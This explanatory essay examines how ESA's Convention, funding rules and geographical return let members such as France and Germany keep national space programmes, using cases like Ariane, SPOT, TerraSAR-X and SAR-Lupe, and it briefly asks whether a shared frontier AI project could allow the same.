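# National space programmes alongside ESA membership, and whether a shared AI project could allow the same

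## What ESA members agreed to share and what they kept

The European Space Agency (ESA) is an intergovernmental organisation through which 23 European states build satellites, rockets and space probes together. It is separate from the European Union, and Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom belong only to ESA. Ten governments signed its founding treaty in Paris on 30 May 1975, merging an older science organisation (ESRO) with an older rocket organisation (ELDO). The treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of a European Space Agency* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1981), gave ESA the task of integrating its members' national space programmes into a European one "progressively and as completely as possible".

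Fifty years later, the national programmes still exist, meaning space projects that a government pays for and controls itself, outside its ESA contribution. France runs its projects through its space agency, CNES, Germany through the German Space Agency at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and Italy through its space agency, ASI. All three also make their own agreements with governments outside ESA. These three countries are ESA's largest funders and also kept the most space activity outside it.

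Governments that consider pooling their work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, must also decide what members may still do alone. A joint project meant to catch up with a rival could probably allow members to keep separate programmes, as ESA has, but one meant to slow or cap development might fail if even one member kept its own frontier programme.

### How members pay and what they get back

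Every ESA member must take part in the mandatory activities, which include the science programme, basic technology research, studies of future projects and education. Each state pays in proportion to its national income, up to 25% of the total. The Council, where each member has one vote, sets the budget for these activities five years at a time by unanimous decision, so any one government can block an increase.

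Rockets, Earth observation, telecommunications, navigation and human spaceflight are optional. Once the Council accepts an optional programme by majority vote, a state that doesn't want to take part has three months to declare itself "not interested". The remaining states sign a declaration that sets out the budget, the timetable and each participant's share. A participant may withdraw if costs overrun by more than 20%.

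Most of ESA's money goes to optional programmes. At the 2025 funding round, Germany put about €1.3 billion into mandatory programmes and about €3.8 billion into optional ones, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025). ESA's legal adviser, Lafferranderie, had already put the optional share at over 80% of the agency's funds in *The European Space Agency*, a 1995 paper that gave his personal views. He also noted that states were moving away from contributing in proportion to national income, and that how much they offered depended largely on the industrial work they expected in return.

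ESA manages that expectation through geographical return, the practice of placing contracts in each member state roughly in proportion to what the state pays. Annex V of the Convention defines it with a ratio:

$$\text{return coefficient} = \frac{\text{state's share of the value of all contracts}}{\text{state's share of all contributions}}$$

ESA weights contracts by technological interest, so a contract for an advanced instrument counts for more than one for routine work. A state's return coefficient is its firms' share of the weighted contracts divided by its share of the contributions, and the ideal is 1. A state that pays 20% of the contributions and whose firms win 15% of the weighted contracts has a coefficient of 0.75, below the Convention's floor of 0.8. The Director General must then propose measures to correct the imbalance within a year and, if they fail, further measures that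 override the ordinary contracting rules. Lafferranderie reports that ministers later raised the floor to 0.9 and then 0.95 for limited periods. He adds that participants also seek a full return within each optional programme, which he calls impossible to achieve.

He credits the rule with a decisive part in building up European space industry, but also records complaints that it adds cost and fits poorly with free competition. The rule also kept in place the engineers and factories that a national programme could draw on, whether or not its drafters intended this. A government that paid into ESA did not have to run down its own space firms, because much of the money came back to them as work.

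Even the mandatory science programme depends on national budgets. ESA pays for the spacecraft, launch and operations, while member states develop the scientific instruments. For LISA, a gravitational-wave observatory due to start work in 2035, DLR is supplying the central measuring device using funds from Germany's national space programme. States can also pay for instruments through PRODEX, an optional ESA programme. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the official record of the 2025 round, lists €730 million from Belgium and €567 million from Switzerland for PRODEX, and has no entry for France, Germany or Italy. The most likely explanation is that these three big members prefer to pay for instruments from their national budgets.

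### The clauses on national programmes

The Convention's preamble first justifies pooling on the ground that space activity costs more than any single European country can afford. It then cites the European Space Conference's decision, made in December 1972 and confirmed in July 1973, to integrate national programmes into a European one "as far and as fast as reasonably possible". A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but creates no duties by itself, and this wording lets governments differ widely about what is reasonable.

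Article II(c) makes integration one of the agency's purposes, "in particular as regards the development of applications satellites", which provide services such as telecommunications or weather data. It gives the agency the task of co-ordinating and integrating, but it neither obliges a government to hand over a programme nor gives the agency a means of taking one.

Under Article V.3, members supply information on new projects "in good time", and ESA arranges consultations, carries out any evaluation it thinks necessary and drafts rules on integration. The Council can adopt those rules only by a unanimous vote of all members, so any state can veto a rule that would limit its national programme. The Convention requires only a two-thirds majority for many other important decisions, including appointing or dismissing the Director General, adopting the annual budget and expelling a member. A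 two-thirds majority can also make recommendations to governments on harmonising their programmes, but governments may ignore them.

Article VI.2 requires ESA and its members to give first priority to making good use of existing facilities, such as test centres and ground stations. They may not set up new ones "without having first examined the possibility of using the existing means". This is about as close as the Convention comes to prohibiting duplication, but a government that examines ESA's test chamber and finds it unsuitable has complied and can build its own.

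The Convention's purposes include integrating national programmes, but several other articles make sense only if those programmes carry on. Article IX lets a member use ESA's facilities for "its own programmes", at its own cost, and lets the Council approve agency help for a project that one member runs outside ESA's programmes. Article VIII covers rockets that a single member state has developed. Governments still use these provisions. The 2025 record includes €15 million from Spain for its national Earth observation programme under the articles on services, assistance and facilities.

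### Annex IV, step by step

The detailed procedure is in Annex IV, headed "Internationalisation of national programmes". It covers "any new civil space project" that a member intends to undertake alone or with another member, and its stated objective is that the initiating state should open the project to the others within ESA. In the Foreign and Commonwealth Office print the steps run in this order:

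1. The government notifies ESA's Director General before phase B, the project definition phase. Space projects move through lettered phases, and after phase B there is much less left for a partner to influence.
2. It times and frames its offer so that other members could take on "a significant share of the work involved". If that is impracticable, or if it wants conditions on who does what, it gives ESA an early indication.
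3. It explains how it proposes to manage the project technically, and why.
4. It uses its "best endeavours to accommodate all reasonable responses", subject to agreement on cost and on the division of work, and within the time that the project's own decisions allow.
5. If the project is to run as an ESA optional programme, it submits a formal proposal. A poor response from the other members is not by itself a reason to keep the project out of ESA.

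If a government does all of this in good faith and finds no partners on terms it likes, it can build the satellite alone without breaking any rules. Annex IV does not ban separate projects, require a test of whether they duplicate ESA projects, or give the Council power to delay them.

It also contains no penalty, although the Convention as a whole does. The annexes are an integral part of the treaty, any member can take a dispute about them to binding arbitration under Article XVII, and two thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to fulfil its obligations under Article XVIII. In principle, a state that never notified anything could therefore lose its membership. In practice, expulsion would be far out of proportion to a failure to notify, especially if the state pays a fifth of the budget, and arbitrators would struggle to rule that a government had not used its best endeavours.

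The Convention's clauses on money are stricter. Those on geographical return set a numerical target, a quarterly calculation, a review every three years and a deadline for correcting shortfalls. A member whose arrears exceed its assessed contributions for the current year loses its vote, unless two thirds of the members excuse it. The drafters knew how to write a strict obligation, and they wrote a weaker one for national programmes. The Council could strengthen it without a new treaty by amending Annex IV, but the vote must be unanimous, so any member could veto the change.

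Two kinds of project fall almost entirely outside Annex IV. One is military projects, such as those in the €35 billion plan for space security and defence that Germany has adopted, because the annex applies only to civil projects. The Convention limits ESA to "exclusively peaceful purposes", which for decades kept most defence work out of the agency too. This has begun to change. ESA now has a mandate to use space applications for "non-aggressive defence purposes", which ESA (2025) describes as a historic change. The mandate widens what members may do together, but they remain as free as before to do military work alone.

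The other gap is in the rules on deals with states outside ESA, such as a joint mission with NASA. Members must try to ensure that such projects do not prejudice ESA's objectives. They must also inform ESA about them, but only "in so far as they judge that this would not prejudice the projects", so the government that wants the deal decides whether disclosure would harm it. Article III similarly lets a state withhold technical information it obtained outside the agency if sharing it would conflict with the state's security or its agreements with third parties.

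### How far governments applied the clauses

After twenty years, Lafferranderie wrote that some of the Convention's aims had proved over-ambitious, and that members had perhaps misunderstood them and had not pursued them diligently enough. One of those aims was "Europeanisation", turning national programmes into European ones. He also listed questions that the drafters had never answered, including what roles national and European programmes should each have, how to treat military activity, and whether European or national facilities should have priority. An agency's own lawyer has little reason to understate how well its treaty works, so his admission deserves some weight. But it is still a practitioner's impression, and he did not count the projects that governments notified or those they should have notified and did not.

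Some national programmes did become European. Lafferranderie cites the weather satellite Meteosat and the Ariane rocket, and he treats both as part of the experience that led up to the Convention. By the 1990s he also saw movement the other way, with ESA delegating tasks to national agencies and using national facilities in place of its own, and members beginning to deliver nationally built hardware instead of cash. Some delegations complained that this amounted to dismantling the agency.

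Applications satellites are the one field that Article II(c) singles out, yet their operational services became European largely outside ESA. The drafters "had to stop half-way", as he puts it, because the Convention lets ESA run such services only at the users' expense. Two separate European organisations, Eutelsat and Eumetsat, took over responsibility for telecommunications and weather satellites in service.

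Two decades later, Ferrazzani (2016), in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution*, wrote that public bodies in Europe pursue space activities "at parallel and legitimate levels" (regional, national and European), and no longer treated national programmes as due to be absorbed. He thought the parallel levels could be a strength if the bodies co-ordinated their plans. He also described annual meetings at which members exchange information on those plans, and called the results "first steps". That description is hard to reconcile with steady use of the notification procedure since 1975, though the meetings may cover broader strategies than the single projects covered by Annex IV. Neither lawyer mentions a member that faced arbitration or expulsion over a national project.

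Both add that for several smaller members, ESA *is* the national space agency, or the nearest thing they have to one. Those states had little of their own to integrate, so the Convention's aim required them to give up little.

### The money in 2025

ESA's members settle most of its funding at ministerial meetings, held roughly every three years. *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (SpacePolicyOnline, 2025) reported that at the most recent meeting, in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, the Director General asked for €22.254 billion and the ministers approved €22.070 billion. ESA revised the total to €22.3 billion a few days later. The package is the largest in the agency's history, up 31% from 2022, or 17% after inflation. Most of it covers three years, but the mandatory budget covers five.

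Published figures for Germany differ because they use different price levels. DLR gives about €5.4 billion at current economic conditions and about €5.1 billion, or 23% of the total, on ESA's 2025 basis. Payload's *ESA Secures Record Funding Levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* gives the figures first announced, which were €5.07 billion for Germany, €3.6 billion for France and €3.46 billion for Italy. DLR lists France and Italy at about 16% each, which fits those amounts. Together the three countries supply about 55% of the package.

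The official record does not establish the national totals, because it lists optional programmes separately, uses prices from different years, and omits the mandatory budget. It does confirm individual figures in DLR's account and shows how differently the three governments choose among optional programmes. The amounts below are in millions of euros at 2025 prices and come from the final tables ESA issued on 1 December 2025.

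| Optional programme | Germany | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (space station, Moon, Mars) | 885.0 | 342.0 | 834.7 |
| FutureEO (Earth observation research) | 564.4 | 243.0 | 342.0 |
| European Launcher Challenge (new commercial rockets) | 363.5 | 179.0 | none |
| Ariane 6 operations (SEATS programme) | 158.7 | 536.6 | 101.4 |
| Vega C operations (SEATS programme) | none | 23.2 | 46.1 |

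France pays more than half of the Ariane 6 line. Germany puts twice as much as France into the challenge for new rockets, and two of the five companies selected for it are German. Italy stays out of the challenge and pays half the cost of the smaller Vega C. A government can thus follow a national preference in rockets while staying in ESA, which makes it harder to sort European space activity into "national" and "shared" by who signs the contract.

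Public spending on space in Europe totalled €13.5 billion in 2025, according to the space economy report that ESA (2026) published in July. This was 12% more than in 2024, mainly because national defence budgets grew. The figure combines ESA's budget, the European Union's space programme, Eumetsat, and the civil and military programmes of the EU states, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It is not directly comparable with the Bremen package, which covers several years.

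ESA estimates the civil share at 84%, which leaves a little over €2 billion for defence. It classifies money by the organisation that provides the funding, and counts everything in its own programmes and the EU's as civil, even where a defence ministry contributed or the satellites have military uses. Germany's defence ministry, for example, pledged about €292 million to ESA at Bremen, all of which would count as civil under the rule used for 2025. If money were classified by its purpose instead, the civil share would probably be somewhat lower than 84%.

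### Replacement, supplement and hedge

A national programme can relate to a shared one in three ways, and we cannot tell which from the spending totals. An invented country can illustrate all three.

Replacement means that a national activity ends because the shared body now does it. For example, a country with its own weather satellite joins a shared weather programme, lets its satellite run out of fuel, and orders no successor. Article II(c) was written with replacement in mind.

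A supplement is a national activity that the shared body does not carry out. For example, a country might fly a small satellite to measure the snow on its own mountains because its power stations depend on the meltwater and no partner would pay for it.

A hedge is a national activity that a state keeps so that it still has the capability if the shared body fails it or decides against it. For example, a country might launch everything on the shared rocket but still fund a team of engineers and a test stand to keep firing rocket engines it has no current plan to fly. If the partners fell out, or refused to launch one of its satellites, the country could use that team and test stand to start rebuilding its own launch capability.

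A supplement and a hedge differ in motive, and governments do not always write their motives down. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the project would still be worth having if the shared body never failed and never refused a member's request. The snow satellite would be, but the engine stand would not. Real projects are often harder to sort, because a satellite that serves national users every day also keeps together the people who could build the next one.

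## France: a national rocket given up, national satellites kept

In November 1965 the French rocket Diamant carried a small satellite, Astérix, into orbit. According to the OECD's *The Space Economy at a Glance 2026* (2026), this made France the third country, after the Soviet Union and the United States, to reach orbit on its own launcher. Ten years later the French government ended Diamant and put its money into Ariane, a larger rocket shared with European partners. Within three years of Diamant's last flight, it decided to build SPOT, a national Earth observation satellite that most of those partners had declined to join.

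The same agency, CNES, ran both projects, so their outcomes must have differed because of what each one cost, who led it and what France wanted it for.

### Diamant and Ariane

Diamant could lift up to about 200 kilograms into a low orbit. The communications satellites of the 1970s were generally heavier and had to reach an orbit 36,000 kilometres up, so France needed either a much bigger rocket or somebody else's. It had been trying to build the bigger one through ELDO, the rocket organisation that preceded ESA. Britain built the first stage of ELDO's Europa rocket, France the second and Germany the third, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. Krige and Russo (2000), in *A History of the European Space Agency*, record years of disputes among the partners. In 1965 and 1966 France wanted ELDO to go straight to a more powerful version, while Britain threatened to withdraw and won concessions.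 By 1970 the European effort was close to collapse. The United States was also reluctant to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, without limits on its use, which gave France another reason to want its own way to reach high orbit.

CNES responded with a three-stage design that drew on French engine work from the 1960s. In July 1973 European ministers accepted it as part of a bargain in which each large country led the project it cared about most. France got the rocket, Germany a laboratory to fly inside the American space shuttle, and Britain a maritime communications satellite. Eleven countries launched the Ariane programme, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France, a major player in European space policy* (2026). France agreed to pay a little over 60% of the development cost and to cover most of any large overrun. Germany, the next largest contributor, paid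 about a fifth.

ESA was formally responsible for Ariane but delegated management to CNES, whose engineers set the specifications and supervised the contracts. French firms led the construction, and the rocket flew from the French base at Kourou in French Guiana. France had no national satellite launcher after Diamant's last flight in September 1975, more than four years before the first Ariane lifted off in December 1979.

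France formally replaced its national rocket with a shared one, but it gave up little. Its partners paid more than a third of the cost of a rocket that a French agency had designed and continued to manage. France mainly lost the right to decide alone on the budget or on a successor. A country that paid a tenth of the cost could not have got such terms. The end of Diamant is therefore weak evidence that a government will close a national programme in favour of one that somebody else leads.

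France also kept rocket expertise outside ESA. Diamant grew out of French ballistic missile research, and ArianeGroup, which leads the construction of Ariane today, also builds the missiles for France's nuclear submarines.

Leadership is still expensive for France, which carries the largest share of Ariane 6's operating support. *Recherche et enseignement supérieur* (Chaize, 2025), a Senate committee's opinion on the 2026 budget, puts the support the rocket will need by 2027 at €290 million to €340 million a year, even though a launch costs about 40% less than on Ariane 5. In return, CNES still manages the base in French Guiana and develops launch pads there. In written answers to deputies before a hearing on renewing his appointment, CNES head François Jacq described it as the only agency in Europe able to develop a launch pad like Ariane 6's (Saint-Martin and Jacq, 2026, *Questionnaire*).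 He had good reason to make a strong case for his agency, but CNES did build that pad.

The risk of relying on one shared rocket became clear in 2023. Ariane 5 made its last flight that July, and Ariane 6 did not fly until July 2024. The finance committee of the French Sénat points out in its report on the 2026 budget bill that Europe had no heavy launcher of its own during that year. France had no national one to fall back on. In 2024 Europe launched satellites for Galileo, its navigation system, on the American Falcon 9. The French military observation satellite CSO-3 flew on Ariane 6 in March 2025. Keeping Diamant in service would not have helped, since satellites like these weigh several times what it could lift. France would have needed a second heavy rocket as a backup, and it had looked for partners because a heavy rocket cost so much.

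### SPOT

In the mid-1970s, CNES designed SPOT, a satellite that would photograph land in enough detail for mapmakers, geologists and agriculture ministries. France offered it to ESA's members in the late 1970s, but too few wanted to pay, so in 1978 the French government decided to go ahead with Belgium and Sweden, which each took a small share. The first SPOT satellite launched on an Ariane rocket in February 1986. It could pick out details 10 metres across, compared with 30 metres for the best American Landsat images of the time.

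The other members probably stayed out for several reasons. Landsat images had been available to European users since the early 1970s, so a government could wait and still have images to use. ESA's own studies were leading towards a different kind of satellite, which would observe oceans and ice by radar. CNES had also already settled much of SPOT's design, so foreign firms could hope for less of the work. Governments did not have to explain why they declined, so it is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

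France did most of what is required by Annex IV, the Convention's procedure for opening national projects to other members. It invited them to take part before it started building, and it took in the two governments that responded. The procedure did not yet formally bind France, because the Convention came into force only in October 1980 and ESA operated provisionally until then.

France's compliance looks weaker on two points. Belgium and Sweden ended up with a few per cent each, hardly the "significant share" that an offer should make possible. Despite the poor response, France could also have proposed SPOT as a small optional programme with three participants, but it kept the management at CNES. France was paying nearly the whole cost, so it had little to gain from ESA's contracting rules. SPOT can count as a success for Annex IV only if the procedure can succeed without bringing satellites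 into the agency.

SPOT began as a supplement, since ESA had nothing like it, but became more of a hedge as French engineers found other uses for it. They based the Helios military observation satellites, which first flew in 1995, on SPOT's platform, the part of a satellite that supplies power and keeps it pointing the right way. ESA also benefited from SPOT, although most of its members had turned the project down. It used the same platform for ERS-1, its first radar satellite, launched in 1991.

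The French state eventually stopped paying for SPOT. Airbus financed the sixth and seventh satellites commercially, and since 2015 the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, which ESA develops, have supplied free images at 10-metre resolution. CNES has moved on to projects that nobody else in Europe was doing. CO3D, a group of small satellites launched in 2025, produces three-dimensional models of the Earth's surface for civil and military users. CNES told Airbus what data it wanted and let the company design the satellites. Microcarb, also launched in 2025, measures carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and is a precursor to a larger European Union mission. In cases like this, a national programme develops the risky first version and the shared programme takes over the routine service. This is a slower kind of integration than the Convention's drafters had in mind.

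France shared Ariane with partners but kept its own satellites largely because of cost. It could not pay for a heavy rocket alone, and a rocket also needs a steady supply of satellites to launch, which partners could help provide. France could afford an imaging satellite by itself, and it had military reasons to know how to build one.

### Which budget gives way first

France pays for ESA and for CNES from the same budget line, programme 193, "space research". The government's budget bill for 2026 proposed €1,848 million for it. According to the Sénat, €1,090 million of this (59%) was for ESA. The other €758 million was for the national side, mainly CNES.

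CNES also receives money from programme 191, which funds research with both civil and military uses. The bill proposed €150 million for it. Chaize lists €22 million of that for the atomic energy commission, which leaves about €128 million for CNES. Including this money lowers ESA's share of the combined sum to about 55%. Neither figure covers the defence ministry's own satellites or France's share of the European Union's space programme. The OECD estimates all French civil space spending in 2025, including payments to the EU programme and Eumetsat, at €2,443 million.

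Programme 193 lost funding three times in 2025. The year's budget law cut it by €91 million, a decree in April cancelled another €94.5 million, and the year-end finance bill took €99 million from the reserve that the government holds back. Henriet and Bouloux (2025), who reported on this budget for the National Assembly's finance committee, argued in *Amendement n° II-CF1577* that the cuts had not affected ESA and CNES equally. They wrote that France held enough cash at ESA to absorb ESA's share, but that CNES had to take €80 million out of its own reserves and postpone some programmes. CNES would end the year with €150 million of free cash, they wrote, which is less than two months' spending.

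ESA holds this cash because some of its programmes have run slowly and members have paid ahead of the work. The Sénat reports that France's balance was €663 million at the end of 2023 and was forecast to fall to €391 million by the end of 2025, which supports the first half of the rapporteurs' claim.

Figures that Jacq gave in April 2026 complicate the second half. He reports that CNES saved €100 million in 2025, with €50 million from reserves, €40 million from postponing projects and €10 million from running costs, and that France saved another €100 million on its contribution to ESA. The rapporteurs' €80 million may have been a forecast that turned out too high, since they wrote with two months of the year left, or it may include something that Jacq leaves out.

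By Jacq's figures, ESA and CNES gave up the same amount, but CNES lost a larger share of its budget, which is smaller. France made the ESA saving by drawing down a bank balance there, while CNES made its saving by postponing projects.

The 2026 bill fits the same pattern. It raised programme 193 by €46 million but cut CNES's own funding by €13 million, so the increase almost certainly went to ESA. By then, CNES's own funding from the programme had fallen by €76 million, or 10%, since 2024. The Sénat's finance committee calls this funding the part of the budget that the government can steer, because France has to cover its ESA commitments. In France's recent budgets, then, the shared programme has put pressure on the national one's funding, though a critic of national programmes might expect the reverse.

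Legal commitment isn't the only reason. Chaize says that before the Bremen meeting the government considered a historically low pledge to ESA. French space companies and the Senate objected, and the government settled on about €3.6 billion, up from €3.2 billion. A lower sum could have put France third among contributors, behind Italy. Through geographical return, it would also have reduced the work going to Thales Alenia Space and Airbus, which were already cutting jobs. Ministers' pledges are easy to compare because they come out on the same day, while few people outside CNES notice when the agency delays a satellite by a year.

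Requests for more money followed the same pattern. In *Amendement n° II-311*, Martin, Bonnet and colleagues (2025) proposed an extra €233 million for programme 193, all of it justified by the coming ESA pledge. They noted that France had kept its previous pledge even though the government cancelled €192 million of the programme in 2024. Henriet and Bouloux asked for €20 million for CNES. The finance committee adopted their amendment, but the bill then counted as rejected by the Assembly, so the committee's vote did not secure the money.

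France can't draw on its balance at ESA for much longer, having used €272 million of it in two years. The Bremen pledge comes to roughly €1.2 billion a year if France pays it evenly over three years, which is more than the €1.09 billion in the 2026 bill. Unless later budgets grow, France will have to use up more of the balance, pay ESA late or cut CNES further. Jacq already expects that CNES will have to save €135 million between 2026 and 2028. President Macron offered some relief at a space summit in Paris in September 2026, promising €40 million more through CNES for an Earth observation programme, according to News Tank's *Sommet international sur l'espace*.

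### Missions with NASA, China and Japan

CNES also builds missions with agencies outside ESA. The partners usually exchange no money. Each builds its own part and pays for any changes that the other's decisions force on it. Jacq claims that CNES and ESA are the only European agencies able to work this way with countries as different as the United States, China and India, and that ESA finds it politically harder because it is an intergovernmental body. The first claim is probably too strong, since the German and Italian agencies have also built missions with NASA. The second is more convincing, because an ESA agreement with China has to be acceptable to a Council of 23 governments, while a French one needs only the French government's consent on the European side.

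SWOT, which CNES and NASA launched in 2022, measures the height of oceans, lakes and rivers. It continues a series that began with Topex in 1992 and included three Jason satellites. According to Jacq, satellites have measured sea level continuously for longer than any other quantity. France had a European option, since ESA has flown instruments of this type since ERS-1. But NASA shared the cost of one line of instruments with France for thirty years, during which French scientists and firms became leaders in the field. They did not need to persuade ESA's other members to fund each new satellite. The European Union has since taken on the routine measurements with its Sentinel-6 satellites, much as Sentinel-2 took on part of SPOT's work.

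France worked with China on SVOM, a satellite launched in 2024 to detect gamma-ray bursts, the short flashes of radiation from exploding stars and other violent events. China provided the satellite and the launch, and France contributed instruments. By April 2026 SVOM had detected 258 bursts. ESA considered a gamma-ray mission of its own, Theseus, but in 2021 it selected a Venus orbiter instead. The partnership with China meant that French astronomers who studied these bursts did not have to depend on that decision.

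Callisto differs because it concerns rockets, the field in which France gave up its national programme. It is a small rocket stage, built by the French, German and Japanese space agencies, that should take off, land and fly again, with a first launch planned for 2027. SpaceX's Falcon 9 already does this routinely, but Ariane 6 can't. ESA has a similar project, Themis, so Callisto gives France a second attempt at a technology it can't do without. That makes it the closest of these three missions to a hedge.

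France's bilateral partners can also withdraw from joint work. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NASA's 2026 budget by a quarter, and Chaize warned that this would cancel several programmes in which France takes part. Jacq suggests closer ties with Japan and India. ESA membership does not protect France from this risk, because ESA also relies on the United States. In 2026 Washington dropped the original plan for Gateway, a small space station around the Moon for which Europe was to supply several parts, as Boursorama's *L'Europe peut développer des vols habités à un "coût raisonnable"* (2026) reported.

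### Sovereignty in the 2025–2040 strategy

Macron presented France's National Space Strategy 2025–2040 on 12 November 2025, two weeks before the Bremen meeting. The prime minister's office for defence and national security co-ordinated the drafting, and CNES contributed. Jacq summarises the strategy as having five pillars: sovereignty, defence, industry, science, and Europe and international partnerships. Under the sovereignty pillar, France aims to secure independent national access to space and to make its critical systems more resilient, especially those for defence. Under the Europe pillar, it aims to align French programmes with European priorities, which the French Foreign Ministry calls a central pillar.

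National autonomy in access to space is an odd aim for a country whose only heavy rocket belongs to an ESA programme. French officials deal with this by using "sovereign" for both national and European access. The Sénat, for instance, credits Ariane 6 with restoring sovereign European access. This ambiguity causes no trouble as long as France leads Ariane and its partners keep paying. If the partners lost interest, France would have to choose between national and European access, and the published summaries of the strategy don't indicate which it would choose.

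Jacq lists France's choices at Bremen as ways of carrying out its national strategy through ESA. They include support for Ariane 6 and the Guiana base, and money for Maia, a small French rocket. The Convention's drafters hoped the European programme would absorb national ones, but France now uses it as one way to carry out a national plan.

He is less content with ESA, because in his view its way of making decisions does not necessarily help Europe build projects of sufficient size. He also sees the continent fragmenting, and cites Germany's announcements about its own satellite constellations as an example. He would like the European Commission to set the political direction and draw on the technical expertise of ESA and its member states. That would reduce ESA's say in space policy and leave CNES with much the same role as now.

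## Germany: civil missions at home and a growing military programme

The German satellite constellations that Jacq complains about are military and a recent idea. In civil space, Germany has come closer than France to what the Convention's drafters hoped for. It never built its own satellite launcher, and it sends most of its civil space money through ESA. But it has never closed its national programme, which is older than ESA. A list of funding schemes published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives the programme a start date of 1962 and no end date.

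### One agency, two jobs

The German Space Agency at DLR runs the national programme and handles Germany's dealings with ESA. Its *Countdown* (2026) explains that a federal law, the Space Tasks Transfer Act, lets the agency do this under its own responsibility. For the national programme, it awards grants and orders the space systems that the German state needs. It also represents the government's interests at ESA, according to *Luft- und Raumfahrt* (2026), the space chapter of the federal research report (Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation). Before the Bremen meeting, its staff in Bonn drafted Germany's positions and agreed them with the ministries. The research minister, Dorothee Bär, then led the delegation.

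Because one office does both jobs, it can use national money to prepare for ESA contracts. For example, it can pay a German firm to develop a new instrument and then support an ESA mission that needs one. A federal policy text published by the Bundestag supports national activities partly because they keep Germany able to contribute to joint projects as a useful partner.

DLR is also a large research centre. Its institutes had €546 million for space research in 2024, and the organisation as a whole earned €66 million from ESA. ESA is therefore a customer of DLR, which also helps to set Germany's policy towards ESA.

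According to DLR's *Financing*, Germany's space agency handled €1,578 million in 2024, the latest year with a published split between ESA and the national programme. About €1,247 million (79%) went to ESA and about €331 million (21%) to the national programme. In the French budget bill for 2026, the national side's share of the main space budget line was 41%, almost twice the German share.

Figures for later years are less consistent. The federal research report puts Germany's payment to ESA in 2025 at just over €1.1 billion. Green members of parliament cited a narrower budget line and asked why it had fallen from €1.04 billion in 2024 to €939 million in 2025, with €982 million planned for 2026. The government declined to explain, according to the Bundestag's *Pläne der Bundesregierung für den Raumfahrtsektor* (2025). The same answers put the economics ministry's draft space budget for 2026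 at €1,287 million. Subtracting the €982 million for ESA leaves about €305 million, which is probably close to the national programme's budget.

The German aerospace industry association, BDLI, says the national programme's budget has fallen by 26% since 2022, but it gives no yearly figures to support this. Its *Weiterentwicklung des Raumfahrtprogramms für Innovation und internationale Kooperation (RIKo)* (2026) asks for at least €500 million a year soon and about €1 billion in the long run, much of which would go to BDLI's member firms. The total the agency handled rose by 19% between 2022 and 2024, so if the national part did shrink, it shrank while payments to ESA were growing.

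BDLI blames the budget rules for part of the fall. Satellite projects often run late, which leaves the year's money unspent, and the programme then loses funding automatically. ESA can hold a member's money until the work catches up, as it has for France, so a delay there does less damage.

BDLI also fears that German firms will lose contracts in the European Union's space programme to rivals whose governments paid for the early development. That programme has no geographical return, so firms have to win contracts in open competition. BDLI cites France and Italy as countries that use their national programmes to fund such development. The argument is plausible, but France is now a weaker example, because CNES's own funding from the main space budget line fell by 10% in two years.

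### What the national money bought

Germany launched the radar satellite TerraSAR-X in June 2007. It sends microwave pulses to the ground and builds an image from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. It can pick out details about a metre across.

The satellite cost about €130 million. DLR paid roughly four-fifths, and the manufacturer Astrium, now part of Airbus, paid the rest. In return, Astrium received the exclusive right to sell the images commercially, while DLR kept control of their scientific use. The state carried most of the risk, and the company had a reason to find customers. The partners hoped that sales would help pay for a successor, but none has flown.

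A near-twin, TanDEM-X, followed in June 2010 under a similar partnership. The two satellites fly in formation, often only a few hundred metres apart. One sends a pulse and both record the echo, which reaches them at slightly different times. DLR can calculate the height of the ground from that difference. By 2016 it had a height map of the Earth's entire land surface, with points 12 metres apart.

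TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X supplemented ESA's radar satellites, which had flown since ERS-1 in 1991. ESA designed its radars to cover wide areas of ocean, ice and land in less detail, and it had no pair that flew in close formation. Germany could have offered its two satellites to ESA as an optional programme, but it would then have had to share the work with other countries' firms, and Astrium's exclusive sales rights would have been hard to preserve. The European Union's shared Copernicus programme still benefited, because the height model it now gives away is based on TanDEM-X data, under a licence from Airbus.

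Germany also used national money to work with NASA on GRACE, a mission launched in March 2002 to measure changes in the Earth's gravity. Its two satellites flew about 220 kilometres apart in the same orbit. When the leading satellite approached a large mass, such as an ice sheet, the extra gravity pulled it forward and the gap widened. The gap narrowed again when the same mass pulled the second satellite forward. A microwave link measured these changes to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and scientists used them to make monthly maps of where ice was melting and groundwater was running low.

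German industry built the satellites, and Germany paid roughly a quarter of the cost, provided the launch on a Russian rocket and ran the mission from a control centre near Munich. ESA's gravity satellite, GOCE, launched only in 2009. It mapped the permanent gravity field in finer detail but could not follow changes from month to month. ESA plans its own mission to track those changes in the early 2030s. German scientists would have waited about thirty years for these measurements if they had relied on ESA alone. Instead, they have continued the series with NASA through a second pair of satellites, launched in 2018, and a third planned for 2028.

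BDLI reports that the German government ordered its last large national missions between 2010 and 2015. The most recent to launch was Heinrich Hertz, an experimental communications satellite, in July 2023.

### Trading reconnaissance images with France

Spy satellites were the clearest gap in ESA's work. The Convention's peaceful-purposes rule excluded them, so Germany had no ESA programme to join. In the mid-1990s, Germany discussed sharing the cost of two satellite systems with France, the optical Helios 2 and the radar-based Horus, but dropped out for lack of money.

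The Kosovo war of 1999 changed the government's mind. German aircraft took part in NATO's bombing campaign, but Germany depended on the United States for satellite images and saw only what the Americans chose to share. In 2001 it ordered SAR-Lupe, a group of five small radar satellites, from the Bremen company OHB, and they were launched between 2006 and 2008. SAR-Lupe was a supplement to ESA, which offered nothing similar, and a hedge against the risk that the United States might withhold its images.

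France had good optical satellites but no military radar satellites. Analysts find optical images easier to interpret than radar images, but optical satellites can't see through cloud or take ordinary pictures at night. At a summit in Schwerin in July 2002, the two governments agreed to exchange German radar images for French optical ones. Each country installed ground equipment that let its forces order and receive images from the other's satellites. France could then do without military radar satellites, and Germany could put off buying optical ones.

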